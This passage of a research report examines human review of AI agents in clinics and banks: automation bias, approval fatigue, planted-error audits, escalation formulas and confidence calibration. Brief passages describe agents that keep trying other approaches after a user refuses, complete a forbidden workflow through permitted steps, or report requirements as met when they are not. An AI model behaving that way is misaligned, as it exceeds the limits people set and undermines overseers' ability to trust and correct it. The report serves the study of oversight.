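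The three results are compatible if people follow the AI more often when they see its answer first. That helps when the AI is better than they are, as in the trial by Everett and colleagues, where the AI averaged 87% by itself. Judging first can help only when the AI is wrong and the physician is right and keeps her answer. The participants in the heart-sound experiment had their own answer but often gave it up, because nothing on the screen helped them decide which answer to believe. The GPT-4 system did help with this by listing where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed, with the evidence for and against each diagnosis. That trial included no planted errors, so it remains unknown whether such a comparison would protect a physician from the AI's errors.

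Recording reviewers' first answers can also help a hospital detect that an AI has started to fail, without relying on reviewers to notice. Suppose physicians judging alone are right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent of the AI's. They would disagree with the AI in 30% of cases if it were right 90% of the time, and in 75% of cases if it were always wrong. A hospital that counted the disagreements would quickly see such a change.

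Reviews take longer when the physician judges the case before seeing the AI's answer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, cases took an average of 631 seconds when the AI went first and 688 when the physician did. The physician-first average rose to 723 seconds, 92 more than with the AI first, after the researchers excluded physicians who had not followed the instructions. At that difference, a physician with 25 cases a day would need another 38 minutes.

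The physician's answer can also sway the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of cases when it had seen them first, and in 3% when it had not, even though the AI had been instructed to analyse the case independently. A hospital that asks physicians to judge first should therefore withhold their answers from the agents until the agents have finished.

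### Explanations and confidence scores

An explanation can help a reviewer catch errors if it gives her something to check, but not if it only persuades her.

Xu and colleagues measured the persuasive effect of AI explanations on 623 members of the public, who were asked to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person saw twelve photographs, and the AI was right on ten of them. When people saw only the AI's prediction and a confidence score, their accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points on the photographs it got right and fell by 14.6 points on those it got wrong. With an explanation written by a language model, the rise was 13.4 points and the fall was 21.1 points.

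The written explanation therefore raised reviewers' accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. On these figures, it improves average accuracy if the AI errs in fewer than about 42% of cases, but it lowers the share of the AI's errors that reviewers catch at any error rate. A company that tests its explanations only by average accuracy would conclude that they work, even if their main effect is to make people agree with the AI.

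The physicians' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them, which is possible, since medical students deferred to the AI more on the same task. But without the AI, the physicians named the right condition first only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice had little room to lower their accuracy.

The form of an explanation also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some had no AI. The others received GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation was correct.

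| Form of advice | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Change in accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 81–90% | 25–31% | +5.0 points (could be chance) |
| Five likeliest diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% | +2.5 points (could be chance) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% | +12.2 points |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the AI was right. It did help compared with seeing a list of five possible diagnoses. Compared with seeing only a single diagnosis, it led radiologists to accept more of the right advice, but they rejected wrong advice about equally often. Part of the improvement came from the AI's own accuracy, which was 80% when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When the researchers kept only the cases where the AI performed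 the same in every format, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

The result for the list of five is more useful to a designer, because physicians learn to consider several diagnoses and might expect a list to keep them open-minded. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete, so readers choose from it instead of thinking of other diagnoses. A diagnosis agent that lists five causes of burning urination could make a sixth harder to think of. The list and the reasoning were also longer than the bare diagnosis, at roughly 200 words compared with 63.

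Explanations can raise both accuracy and trust. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions more accurately with explained predictions than with predictions alone. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that explanations also increased dermatologists' confidence and trust. A specialist can check the lesion for the feature the AI describes, while the loan officer who saw only the phrase "irregular income" could not make a similar check.

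An uncertainty display is meant to help the reviewer decide which outputs deserve her effort. Suppose an AI makes 200 errors in 10,000 outputs and marks 1,000 outputs as uncertain, including 120 of the errors. The physician in the earlier example was suspicious of 80% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones. Without the marks, her suspicion is justified about 25% of the time. With them, it is justified about 69% of the time for marked outputs and 13% for unmarked ones. The marks give her good reason to pursue her doubts about the marked outputs, but they may also lead her to dismiss her doubts about the unmarked ones, which contain the other 80 errors.

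The benefit of showing the reviewer an AI's confidence depends on the AI being less certain when it is wrong, and language models are often too confident. Errors also accumulate in a chain of agents, so a screen that shows only the last agent's confidence will mislead the reviewer even if that agent judges its own step correctly. Schlicker and colleagues recommend uncertainty indicators, but their experiment did not include any. In the study by Xu and colleagues, physicians improved most when they saw only the prediction and its confidence score. However, the advantage over the other formats could be due to chance, and no group saw the prediction without the score.

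### Approval requests and fatigue

The clearest measurement of consent fatigue, also called approval fatigue, comes from software development. The AI company Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to use its coding agent. Once per session, the researchers replaced an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

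An automated check blocked 89.0% of the same dangerous commands. The testers caught only six (5%) of the 116 it missed, so using both would have raised the share caught to 89.6% and required a person to read every request.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing approval requests with its automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a physician may read a prescription more carefully than they read a command. But if five agents in a multi-agent system each asked for permission twice per case, the reviewer would reach 50 requests on her fifth case.

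Anthropic also reports that its customers approve 97% of requests. This rate proves little by itself, because if 99% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. The contrast between kinds of request is clearer, as the same customers reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work. They may reject a plan because they have changed their mind rather than because it is dangerous. Still, a plan covers a meaningful piece of work, and customers evidently read it.

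That is an argument for asking the reviewer less often, about larger units of work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit and then showing the reviewer all its changes together. In the bank, this could mean one request for the electrician's whole application instead of separate ones for collecting statements, scoring and drafting the letter. Batching many applicants into one request, however, would make the kind of bulk sign-off alleged at Cigna easier.

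A bank could also reduce the number of requests with standing rules, but these have a drawback. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved actions one by one, while others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

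The rules cut the number of requests from 18 to 10.9 but did not reliably save time, because people had to set them. The share of the seven excessive actions that participants blocked was also 20 percentage points lower with rules. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through, so careless "allow" rules were not the main cause. Receiving fewer requests did not make people more careful with each one. The simulated day may have been too short for fatigue to develop, so the experiment does not contradict Anthropic's finding about long sessions, but it does show that people approve bad requests for reasons besides fatigue.

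A request for approval may not tell the reviewer anything useful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with AI agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to escape hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that requests should state whether the user can undo the action, with stronger warnings if not. It also reports that after one user refused several requests, the agent kept trying other approaches, and the user could not tell whether it still respected the limit. A loan officer who refuses to approve a letter should therefore be able to stop the whole case, not just that version of the letter.

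### What to show after a multi-agent run

A request can also look harmless because the danger lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoices into a file and then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, and the file name is ordinary. To see the problem, the user would have to know how the agent made the file.

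Eighty volunteers each judged 12 such requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays. The third and fourth displays contained the same facts. The third listed the agent's steps in chronological order. The fourth put the user's original instruction first, then the exact action, then one sentence on what the action and the earlier steps would do together, with links to the evidence.

| Display | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Median time |
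|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, original instruction and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising the facts probably helped a little more and saved about five seconds, though its effect on unsafe approvals could be zero after statistical adjustment. When the danger depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of the last two displays.

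People also refused more safe requests as the displays improved. If every mistake is equally harmful, review with any of the four displays reduces mistakes only when at least 15% or 16% of requests are unsafe. If wrongly approving an unsafe request is 20 times as harmful as wrongly refusing a safe one, the threshold falls to just under 1%, and the fuller displays do more good once the share of unsafe requests is clearly higher than that. So the extra 17 seconds are justified for prescriptions that could cause bleeding, but probably not for appointment reminders.

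A clearer display can give false reassurance. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company checked answers that an agent had found on the web. The researchers compared the agent's ordinary record of its steps with a new display that listed the agent's assumptions and each requirement of the task, marked as met, contradicted or unknown.

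Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference too small to mean much in a group of 12. When they correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. The marks came from the agent's own reasoning, so the display showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as arithmetic, and some accepted wrong answers because the agent's plan seemed reasonable.

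Hossain and colleagues avoid this problem by building the display from a record of what the software did, rather than from the agent's account. But in a separate test, their system detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a reviewer would not have received a warning about the others.

For the woman in the clinic, a display along these lines could fit on one screen:

- the order for nitrofurantoin, with the dose
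- the earlier proposal, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, and the warfarin warning that led the agents to drop it
- the facts that could reverse the decision, such as her medicines and kidney function, each with its source and date
- anything the agents looked for and did not find, such as a recent kidney test
- any point on which the agents disagreed, with the evidence on each side

Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues particularly valued learning what the agent had failed to find. The fourth item also addresses the most dangerous case in the clinic, where an order looks tidy and gives no sign that a result is missing.

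The screen can leave out the agents' messages to one another, their search queries and the steps that went as expected, as long as the physician can open them if she has doubts. A visual layout helps her review them. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), people answered questions about a coding agent's run in 44 seconds with a visual record of its steps, compared with 100 seconds with the ordinary log.

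The screen should probably also omit the number of agents that agreed, because unanimous wrong advice strongly swayed people in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment. The number of independent sources would be more informative, with agents that all relied on the history agent's summary counted as one.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

Few institutions know what share of errors their reviewers catch, because they can't count the errors that everyone missed. Airports can measure this share for their screeners with threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the screener spots them. The screener then immediately learns that it was a test.

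Neely (2026) argues in *A human in the loop is not a control* that any executive who relies on human oversight should likewise plant errors in AI outputs. He does not expect a credit officer who approves an agent's output fifty times a day to do better than the physicians in the heart-sound experiment, who knew they were being studied. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planted errors, which they call canaries, and suggest giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training.

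Planting errors makes it practical to measure how many a reviewer catches. At 30 outputs a day and an error rate of 0.5%, a reviewer would need about 133 working days to see 20 real errors, and the hospital would learn of only some of them. If the hospital adds one planted error for every 50 real outputs, she sees 20 in about 33 days. Even then, if she catches 10 of the 20, her true catch rate could be between 30% and 70%. If she catches 50 of 100, the range narrows to 40% to 60%, so this method is better suited to judging a department's review process than an individual reviewer.

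Planting errors may also make reviewers more alert. It would raise the share of the suspicious physician's doubts that are justified from 7% to about 29%, which gives her more reason to follow them up. But the hospital would then be measuring how well she reviews while errors are being planted, and her catch rate may fall if the planting stops.

The result depends on which errors are planted, because a dose that is ten times too high is easier to spot than a missing medicine. The test should therefore include the kinds of errors that the agents really make, such as past ones that the hospital discovered later. It should also include outputs known to be correct, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. No planted order may reach the pharmacy. Anthropic changed only the text that its testers saw, so approving the dangerous command had no effect.

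A hospital could instead monitor reviewers' behaviour, such as how long they spend on each output or whether they open the evidence, both of which Mitchell and colleagues list. This is cheaper, but the results are harder to interpret. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising a coding agent, cautions that someone who does little on the screen may be thinking hard, while someone who clicks a lot may be reviewing superficially. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that all such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well. For example, a physician who knows that the hospital times her can leave the order open while she answers her email.

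### Keeping the skill to review

Reviewers may also lose the knowledge they need to notice errors. The best-known evidence comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland that introduced an AI for detecting polyps. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that experienced physicians performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The physicians found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

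The study gives good reason to watch for a loss of skill but does not yet prove one. It was observational, so something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the mix of patients or the workload. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The physicians may instead have got used to the AI pointing out polyps and searched less actively without it, a habit that might be easier to reverse. The study also measured how well they worked alone, not how well they caught the AI's mistakes.

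Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that overseeing AI agents itself weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does, the less practice its operators get for when they have to take over. They add that if developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write smooth summaries that discourage scrutiny.

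The paper collects research and proposals but does not test whether the measures work together. It also recommends that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI, take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks. Institutions should also keep reviewers independent of those who benefit from an approval, and stop rewarding reviewers for speed. A bank could do this last part immediately by ending bonuses for the number of letters cleared.

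They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a longer plan is still unfolding. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt, and there are no long-term studies of reviewers to settle the matter. They also consider the objection that better displays will solve the problem, and answer that no display can cure the fatigue of a long session. That is consistent with the fall in the catch rate of Anthropic's testers from 17% to 5%.

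If the AI is better than the physician, patients she treats without it for practice receive worse care, a problem the paper barely discusses. Practising on stored cases avoids this. So does judging a case before seeing the AI's answer, because the patient still benefits from that answer. Schlicker and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from judging first, but suggest that it may still help preserve diagnostic skill. Everett and colleagues measured 92 seconds per case, so a physician who judged first in one case in ten would spend about four extra minutes on a day with 25 cases. Nobody has yet tested how much practice is enough.

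## Deciding which cases a person must see

Practice and better displays make reviewers more useful, but a bank that receives a thousand loan applications a day cannot have its officers study them all. It needs an escalation rule that sets in advance which cases the agents must hand to a person. A good rule accounts for how likely the agents are to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do and how well the reviewers perform.

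### When a review is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that the agents are wrong about a case, *L* the loss if their error goes uncorrected, *M* the loss if a reviewer wrongly changes a correct decision, and *c* the cost of the review. As before, *d* is the reviewer's catch rate and *f* is her false override rate.

Without review, the expected loss is *pL*. With review, the bank pays *c*, still suffers the errors she misses and also suffers the errors she adds. Review therefore pays when:

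*pL* > *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fM*

Solving for *p* gives the escalation threshold:

*p* > (*c* + *fM*) / (*dL* + *fM*)

Suppose *L* and *M* are both £10,000, a review costs £20 and *f* is 1%. The top of the fraction is then £120. If the reviewer catches half of the agents' errors, the bottom is £5,100 and the threshold is about 2.4%. If she catches 16%, the bottom is £1,700 and the threshold is about 7%.

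A bank with weak reviewers should therefore send them fewer cases. In this example, the weak reviewer changes as many correct decisions to wrong ones as the good reviewer does but fixes fewer errors, so her reviews help only where errors are common. She does some good if she reviews only the riskiest files, but she would do harm if she reviewed every file.

Of the £120, £100 is the expected loss from wrong overrides and £20 is the cost of the reviewer's time. If the better reviewer's time cost nothing, her threshold would fall only from 2.4% to 2.0%, whereas halving her false override rate would lower it to 1.4%.

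*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) uses a simpler rule that treats the human decision as correct and compares only the cost of escalating with the cost of an error. On the figures above, this rule would escalate every case with more than a 0.2% chance of error, which is a twelfth of the threshold for a reviewer who catches half of the errors.

The threshold also depends on what the agents decided, because some mistakes are worse than others. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studies a model that predicts when a river will be dangerously warm for salmon. Its main example weights a missed warm day 100 times as heavily as a review, and a false alarm three times as heavily. If the reviewer is never wrong, a prediction of "safe" needs review when its chance of error exceeds 1%, but a prediction of "dangerous" needs it only above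 33%. A clinic could likewise have a person review a finding of "no drug interaction" at a much lower chance of error than a warning.

A bank must also decide whose losses to include in *L*. If *L* covers only the interest the bank forgoes, and not the electrician's lost season of work, a wrong refusal counts as a small loss and officers will rarely review refusals.

### When reviewers run out of time

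If more cases exceed the threshold than reviewers can handle, the bank should rank them by the expected saving from a review, *pdL* − (1 − *p*)*fM* − *c*, and work down the list until time runs out. Yu and colleagues prove that such a ranking gives the lowest cost for a fixed number of reviews. If some reviews take longer than others, the bank can rank by expected saving per minute of review instead. Under either ranking, a large loan with a moderate chance of error can come before a small loan with a high one.

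Each review also delays other cases. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this delay as a cost that raises the risk threshold above which a review is worthwhile. If waiting adds £80 to the cost of a review, the better reviewer's threshold rises from 2.4% to 3.9%. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (*To Defer or Not to Defer?*, 2026) built an algorithm that adjusts the threshold to the length of the queue. In a test on medical exam questions, it did better than an algorithm that ignored the queue once experts had fallen behind, but the researchers assumed that experts are always right.

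If the threshold for human review moved with reviewers' workload, the agents would release riskier decisions whenever the reviewers were busy. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, recommend setting a maximum workload per reviewer. When cases exceed it, the institution slows the system down, pauses low-priority agents or adds reviewers. Slowing down suits most loans, which can wait a day, but a hospital's emergency department may have to accept the moving threshold.

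### Estimating the chance of error

The formula is only as accurate as its estimate of *p*. The easiest way to get an estimate is to ask the model how confident it is, or to let it decide when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on tasks that included predicting whether a lender had approved a loan. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half of its cases when its accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same company, escalated half when its accuracy was 91%. If a bank swapped one model for the other, its officers' workload could change greatly even if its policy stayed the same.

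The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as escalating and gave it more room to reason, it made the right choice 87% of the time, up from 65%. Another model, trained on worked examples, chose correctly almost every time when it received an accuracy figure for that type of case, but only about 84% of the time without one. It could compare the costs but could not supply the missing probability. Ordinary code can compare the costs too, so the bank should put its effort into estimating *p*.

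A model's stated confidence may be least useful on difficult cases. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) found that stated confidence did not meaningfully separate right from wrong answers on medical image questions that required several steps of reasoning, though the models tested were small.

A bank can instead run the same case several times and count how often the answers agree. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that repeated sampling gave more accurate confidence estimates than asking the model how confident it was, but took more computing. Every run uses the same information, though, so ten runs on statements from only one of the electrician's accounts could all agree on the wrong income.

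A separate verifier, such as the Mayo Clinic's LLM judge, can also supply *p*. If the costs were the same as in the loan example, a reviewer who catches half of errors should read even the replies the judge passed, because their error rate of 3.8% is above her threshold of 2.4%. A reviewer who catches 16% of errors should read only the replies it flagged.

Finally, software can measure how far a case departs from past data. An applicant with an unusual mix of income and debts may be unlike anyone in the records used to build the model. The estimate of *p* is then unreliable, though the decision may still be right.

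In a chain of agents, accurate confidence at each step does not give accurate confidence in the result. The error rate of the earlier five-step chain could be from 2% to nearly 10%, depending on how much the steps' errors overlapped. The 2.4% threshold lies in that range, so the bank has to measure errors on completed applications. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat an estimate based only on how many steps they had taken.

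The bank also cannot safely clear a case early. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that uncertainty early in a long research task does not predict failure, and cites studies in which confidence at the final step was more informative. The bank should therefore decide whether to escalate a case just before the first action that it cannot easily undo.

### Checking the estimates

Estimates of *p* are calibrated if about 5% of the cases given a 5% chance of error turn out to be wrong. To check this, researchers group past cases by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The average gap, weighted by the size of each group, is the expected calibration error.

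The usual check with ten confidence groups is too coarse for setting a threshold. Error probabilities of 2.4% and 7% correspond to confidence of 97.6% and 93%, both in the top group (90% to 100%). A model could score well overall but be useless for deciding which of these cases to escalate. The bank should check narrower groups near its threshold, which takes a lot of data. With a true error rate of 2.4%, a thousand cases could produce from about 15 to 34 errors by chance.

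Yu and colleagues ran into this problem when they combined six kinds of warning sign into an estimate of *p*. The estimate ranked errors slightly better than the model's own confidence did, but it led to higher costs, equivalent to 0.57 reviews a day against 0.42 for a simple confidence rule. It also sent 44% of days to review, compared with 31% under the confidence rule. The system had to recognise risks of around 1% after learning from only 1,195 examples.

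Good calibration on familiar cases may also disappear on unfamiliar ones. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) asked five models 500 medical exam questions. GPT-5, released in 2025, was right 83% of the time, with an average confidence of 81%. The researchers then replaced each correct option with "insufficient information". GPT-5 chose this option only 19% of the time, but its average confidence was still 69%. GPT-4o chose it 38% of the time but was more confident when wrong. The test is artificial because it removed the right option but no information from the questions, and newer models may do better. But a clinic's agents will sometimes face a patient whose condition is not among their candidate diagnoses.

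One safeguard is to ignore the model's confidence on unfamiliar cases and send them all to a person. When Yu and colleagues applied their model to ten other river stations, this safeguard classed every case as unfamiliar. Reviewing everything gave the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, but only if reviewers were perfect and had unlimited time. A bank entering a new market should therefore expect its escalation rule to require far more staff at first.

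### Withholding unreliable heart measurements

*Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI* (Kabra, Al-Kindi and Balakrishnan, October 2026) shows what selective escalation can achieve with medical images. The study used 1,353 ultrasound examinations from one American hospital to examine two AI models that estimate ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat.

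The researchers trained a second program to predict how far each estimate would be from the hospital's own measurement. Its input was EchoNet's internal representation of the ultrasound video. The system then withheld the estimates with the largest predicted errors. The table shows the average error of the estimates it kept, in percentage points of ejection fraction.

| Share of examinations that get an AI estimate | EchoNet | PanEcho |
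|---|---|---|
| All, with no selection | 6.08 | 5.75 |
| 90% | 5.62 | 5.76 |
| 50% | 5.17 | 5.08 |
| 20% | 3.93 | 4.45 |

Withholding helped, but the hospital would need people to measure four-fifths of the examinations to cut EchoNet's average error by about a third. PanEcho was trained on far more data and produces 39 different measurements. Withholding helped it less, and its errors could not be reliably identified from its internal representation. Kabra and colleagues suggest that such broad models' mistakes may be more scattered and therefore harder to predict.

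Both models did worse on poor-quality images and on images made with a contrast agent. Patients with contrast images were more likely to be obese, and those with poor images were older on average. Both groups also had weaker hearts, and the models tended to overestimate the function of weak hearts. Withholding these estimates protects the patients only if someone measures their hearts promptly, because otherwise the people most at risk wait longest. The study used old records, and nobody read the withheld cases as part of the test.

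### Sending cases to the people who can help

A case that is risky for the agents can be just as hard for a person. Learning-to-defer methods use past decisions to send people the cases they are likely to handle better than the AI. In the formula, *d* and *f* would then vary from case to case. Trade creditors, for example, improved on a credit model mainly when judging private companies about which the model probably had little data.

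Recent work tries to make these methods practical. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) divides suspected fraud cases among several experts without exceeding the number each can handle, though it was tested with simulated experts. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reduces the number of expert judgements needed for training.

More elaborate methods do not always perform better. On the salmon problem, two learning-to-defer methods cost more than twice as much as the simple confidence rule. Yu and colleagues had adapted these methods to a fixed model and trained them on simulated reviewers, so the full versions may perform better than this comparison suggests. Still, a bank should test a new method against a simple, well-calibrated rule and adopt it only if it does better.

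### Triggers that need no probability

A person should review some cases however confident the agents are. Reid and colleagues recommend human review of actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external or novel, and of those where confidence is low. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, also advises human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. The table gives examples for the invented bank and clinic.

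| Trigger | At the bank | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A loan above £50,000 | An unusually high dose |
| Irreversibility | Money leaves the bank | A drug whose effects nobody can reverse |
| A vulnerable person | An applicant who was recently bereaved | A child or a pregnant patient |
| Disagreement among agents | Two agents extract different incomes | Two agents propose different diagnoses |
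| First use of a tool | An agent queries a new tax database | An agent queries a new drug database |

Such rules make sense under the formula. If an error would cost £1 million and the other figures stay the same, a reviewer who catches half of errors should see any case with more than about a 0.02% chance of error. Nobody can estimate *p* that precisely, so it is simpler to escalate every case with that much at stake.

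In October 2026, Bank of America said a person should approve money leaving an account (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Citigroup does not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts. The banks cite liability and safety, but they also have a commercial interest in these limits, because such agents could move customers' idle deposits to products that pay more.

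Disagreement is a useful trigger for human review, but it can create a lot of work. In breast screening, two people often read each mammogram, and a further review, called arbitration, settles the difficult cases. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* found that replacing one reader with AI halved the number of human readings. But arbitrations rose by 142% at a centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and by 22% at one that arbitrated every proposed recall. The study still estimates a 40% saving in reading time. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, by Roy, Sossavi and Molière, concludes that using AI to sort cases beforehand halves radiologists' workload more consistently.

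A disagreement trigger also misses every error the agents share, and none of the other triggers in the table would catch a confident mistake about an ordinary £12,000 loan.

### Random audits of the remaining cases

To find confident errors, people must also examine some cases that no rule escalated. Saketos and colleagues point out that a system gets feedback on its answer only when an expert reviews the case. A run of lucky answers could make one type of case look safe. The system would then stop escalating that type, so it would get no feedback to correct the mistake.

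The algorithm avoids this by using worst-case assumptions about each confidence level until experts have reviewed enough cases. However, it assumes that the model's accuracy at each level stays the same. At a bank, the models, applicants and fraud methods all change, so the audits have to continue even after people have some trust in the system.

The audited cases must be chosen at random. If officers choose files that look suspicious, they will again miss the errors that look normal. Auditors also need more time than ordinary reviewers, because if they catch only 16% of errors, a 2% error rate will look like 0.3%. They should check the facts against an independent source and record the results separately for each risk group and each version of the system.

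### Delay, caps and reversible steps

Instead of asking someone to approve each action, a bank can also reduce the cost of mistakes so that far fewer cases need review. If errors and wrong overrides cost £1,000 instead of £10,000, the threshold for review rises from 2.4% to about 6% for a reviewer who catches half of errors, and from 7% to about 18% for one who catches 16%.

Delaying a decision helps if someone can use the time to find the mistake. A bank achieves little by holding a refusal for three days if the letter just sits in a queue. If the bank sends the applicant the income and accounts it found, he can correct any errors before the refusal takes effect, since he often knows more about these facts than any officer.

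**Caps** limit the damage that agents can do before anyone notices. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) describes payment cards for AI agents that allow anything from a single transaction to a recurring budget. It warns that an agent can stay within its limit and still exceed its purchasing authority, for example by buying the wrong thing. Total spending needs a cap as well as each payment, because a thousand £1,000 mistakes cost as much as a hundred £10,000 ones. As in trading, software has to enforce the limits.

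Reversible steps let agents proceed without committing the institution. An agent can reserve an appointment before confirming it, or prepare a payment without releasing it. Reid and colleagues recommend giving reviewers the authority to roll back these staged actions and to revoke an agent's access to its tools. However, a reversible mistake will remain uncorrected if nobody notices it.

### A thousand loan applications a day

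Suppose the bank no longer requires an officer to approve every letter. The agents handle 1,000 applications a day, which the bank has sorted into four groups by estimated chance of error. The table uses the costs from the start of this section and assumes officers work equally well in every group.

| Chance of error | Applications | Expected errors | Saving per review if officers catch 50% | Saving per review if officers catch 16% |
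|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 | 8 | £1,920 | £560 |
| 20% | 60 | 12 | £900 | £220 |
| 5% | 120 | 6 | £135 | −£35 |
| 0.5% | 800 | 4 | −£95 | −£112 |

Officers who catch half of the errors should review the first three groups, or 200 applications a day. Officers who catch 16% should review only the first two groups, or 80 applications, which would save the bank £24,400 a day. If they reviewed all 1,000, the bank would be £69,000 a day worse off than with no review.

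*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an escalation percentage means little without the number of cases people must handle. Suppose an ordinary review takes 15 minutes, a thorough audit takes 30, and the bank has 35 hours of officers' time a day. It could spend 20 hours on the 80 riskiest applications, five hours on 20 others that trigger a review, and ten hours on 20 random audits. Each escalated file should name the officer responsible, explain why the agents could not settle it, and state which action is on hold.

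About 900 applications remain, with about ten expected errors. If the officers catch half of the errors, most of the 5% group would be worth reviewing, but the officers have no time left. The bank can instead use protections that take less of their time. It can send applicants the figures behind a proposed refusal and wait three days before making it final, and it can cap the total that the agents may lend in a day.

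The audits protect against errors in the estimates. Suppose a software update makes the document agent miss second bank accounts. As a result, 2% of the remaining applications are wrong, but the agents' confidence stays high. Over five working days, the 100 audits have an 87% chance of including at least one such case. The auditor will recognise it if she compares the file with a credit bureau's list of accounts.

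The electrician's file has only about a 2% chance of an audit, because the agents' figures agree, his loan is not large, and no trigger applies. The notice is more likely to help him, since it lists one bank account and he knows he has two. If he is away working for those three days, he needs an easy way to reopen the refusal when he gets home.

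## Where AI already acts without case-by-case approval

The invented bank lets its agents decide about 900 loan applications a day without an officer seeing them. Real hospitals and banks have also delegated decisions, but nearly always to software that does one task rather than to chains of LLM agents. These cases differ greatly in the evidence gathered before delegation, the limits placed on the software, and the results.

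### Eye screening without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if the damage isn't treated in time. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system it allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph both of the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year.

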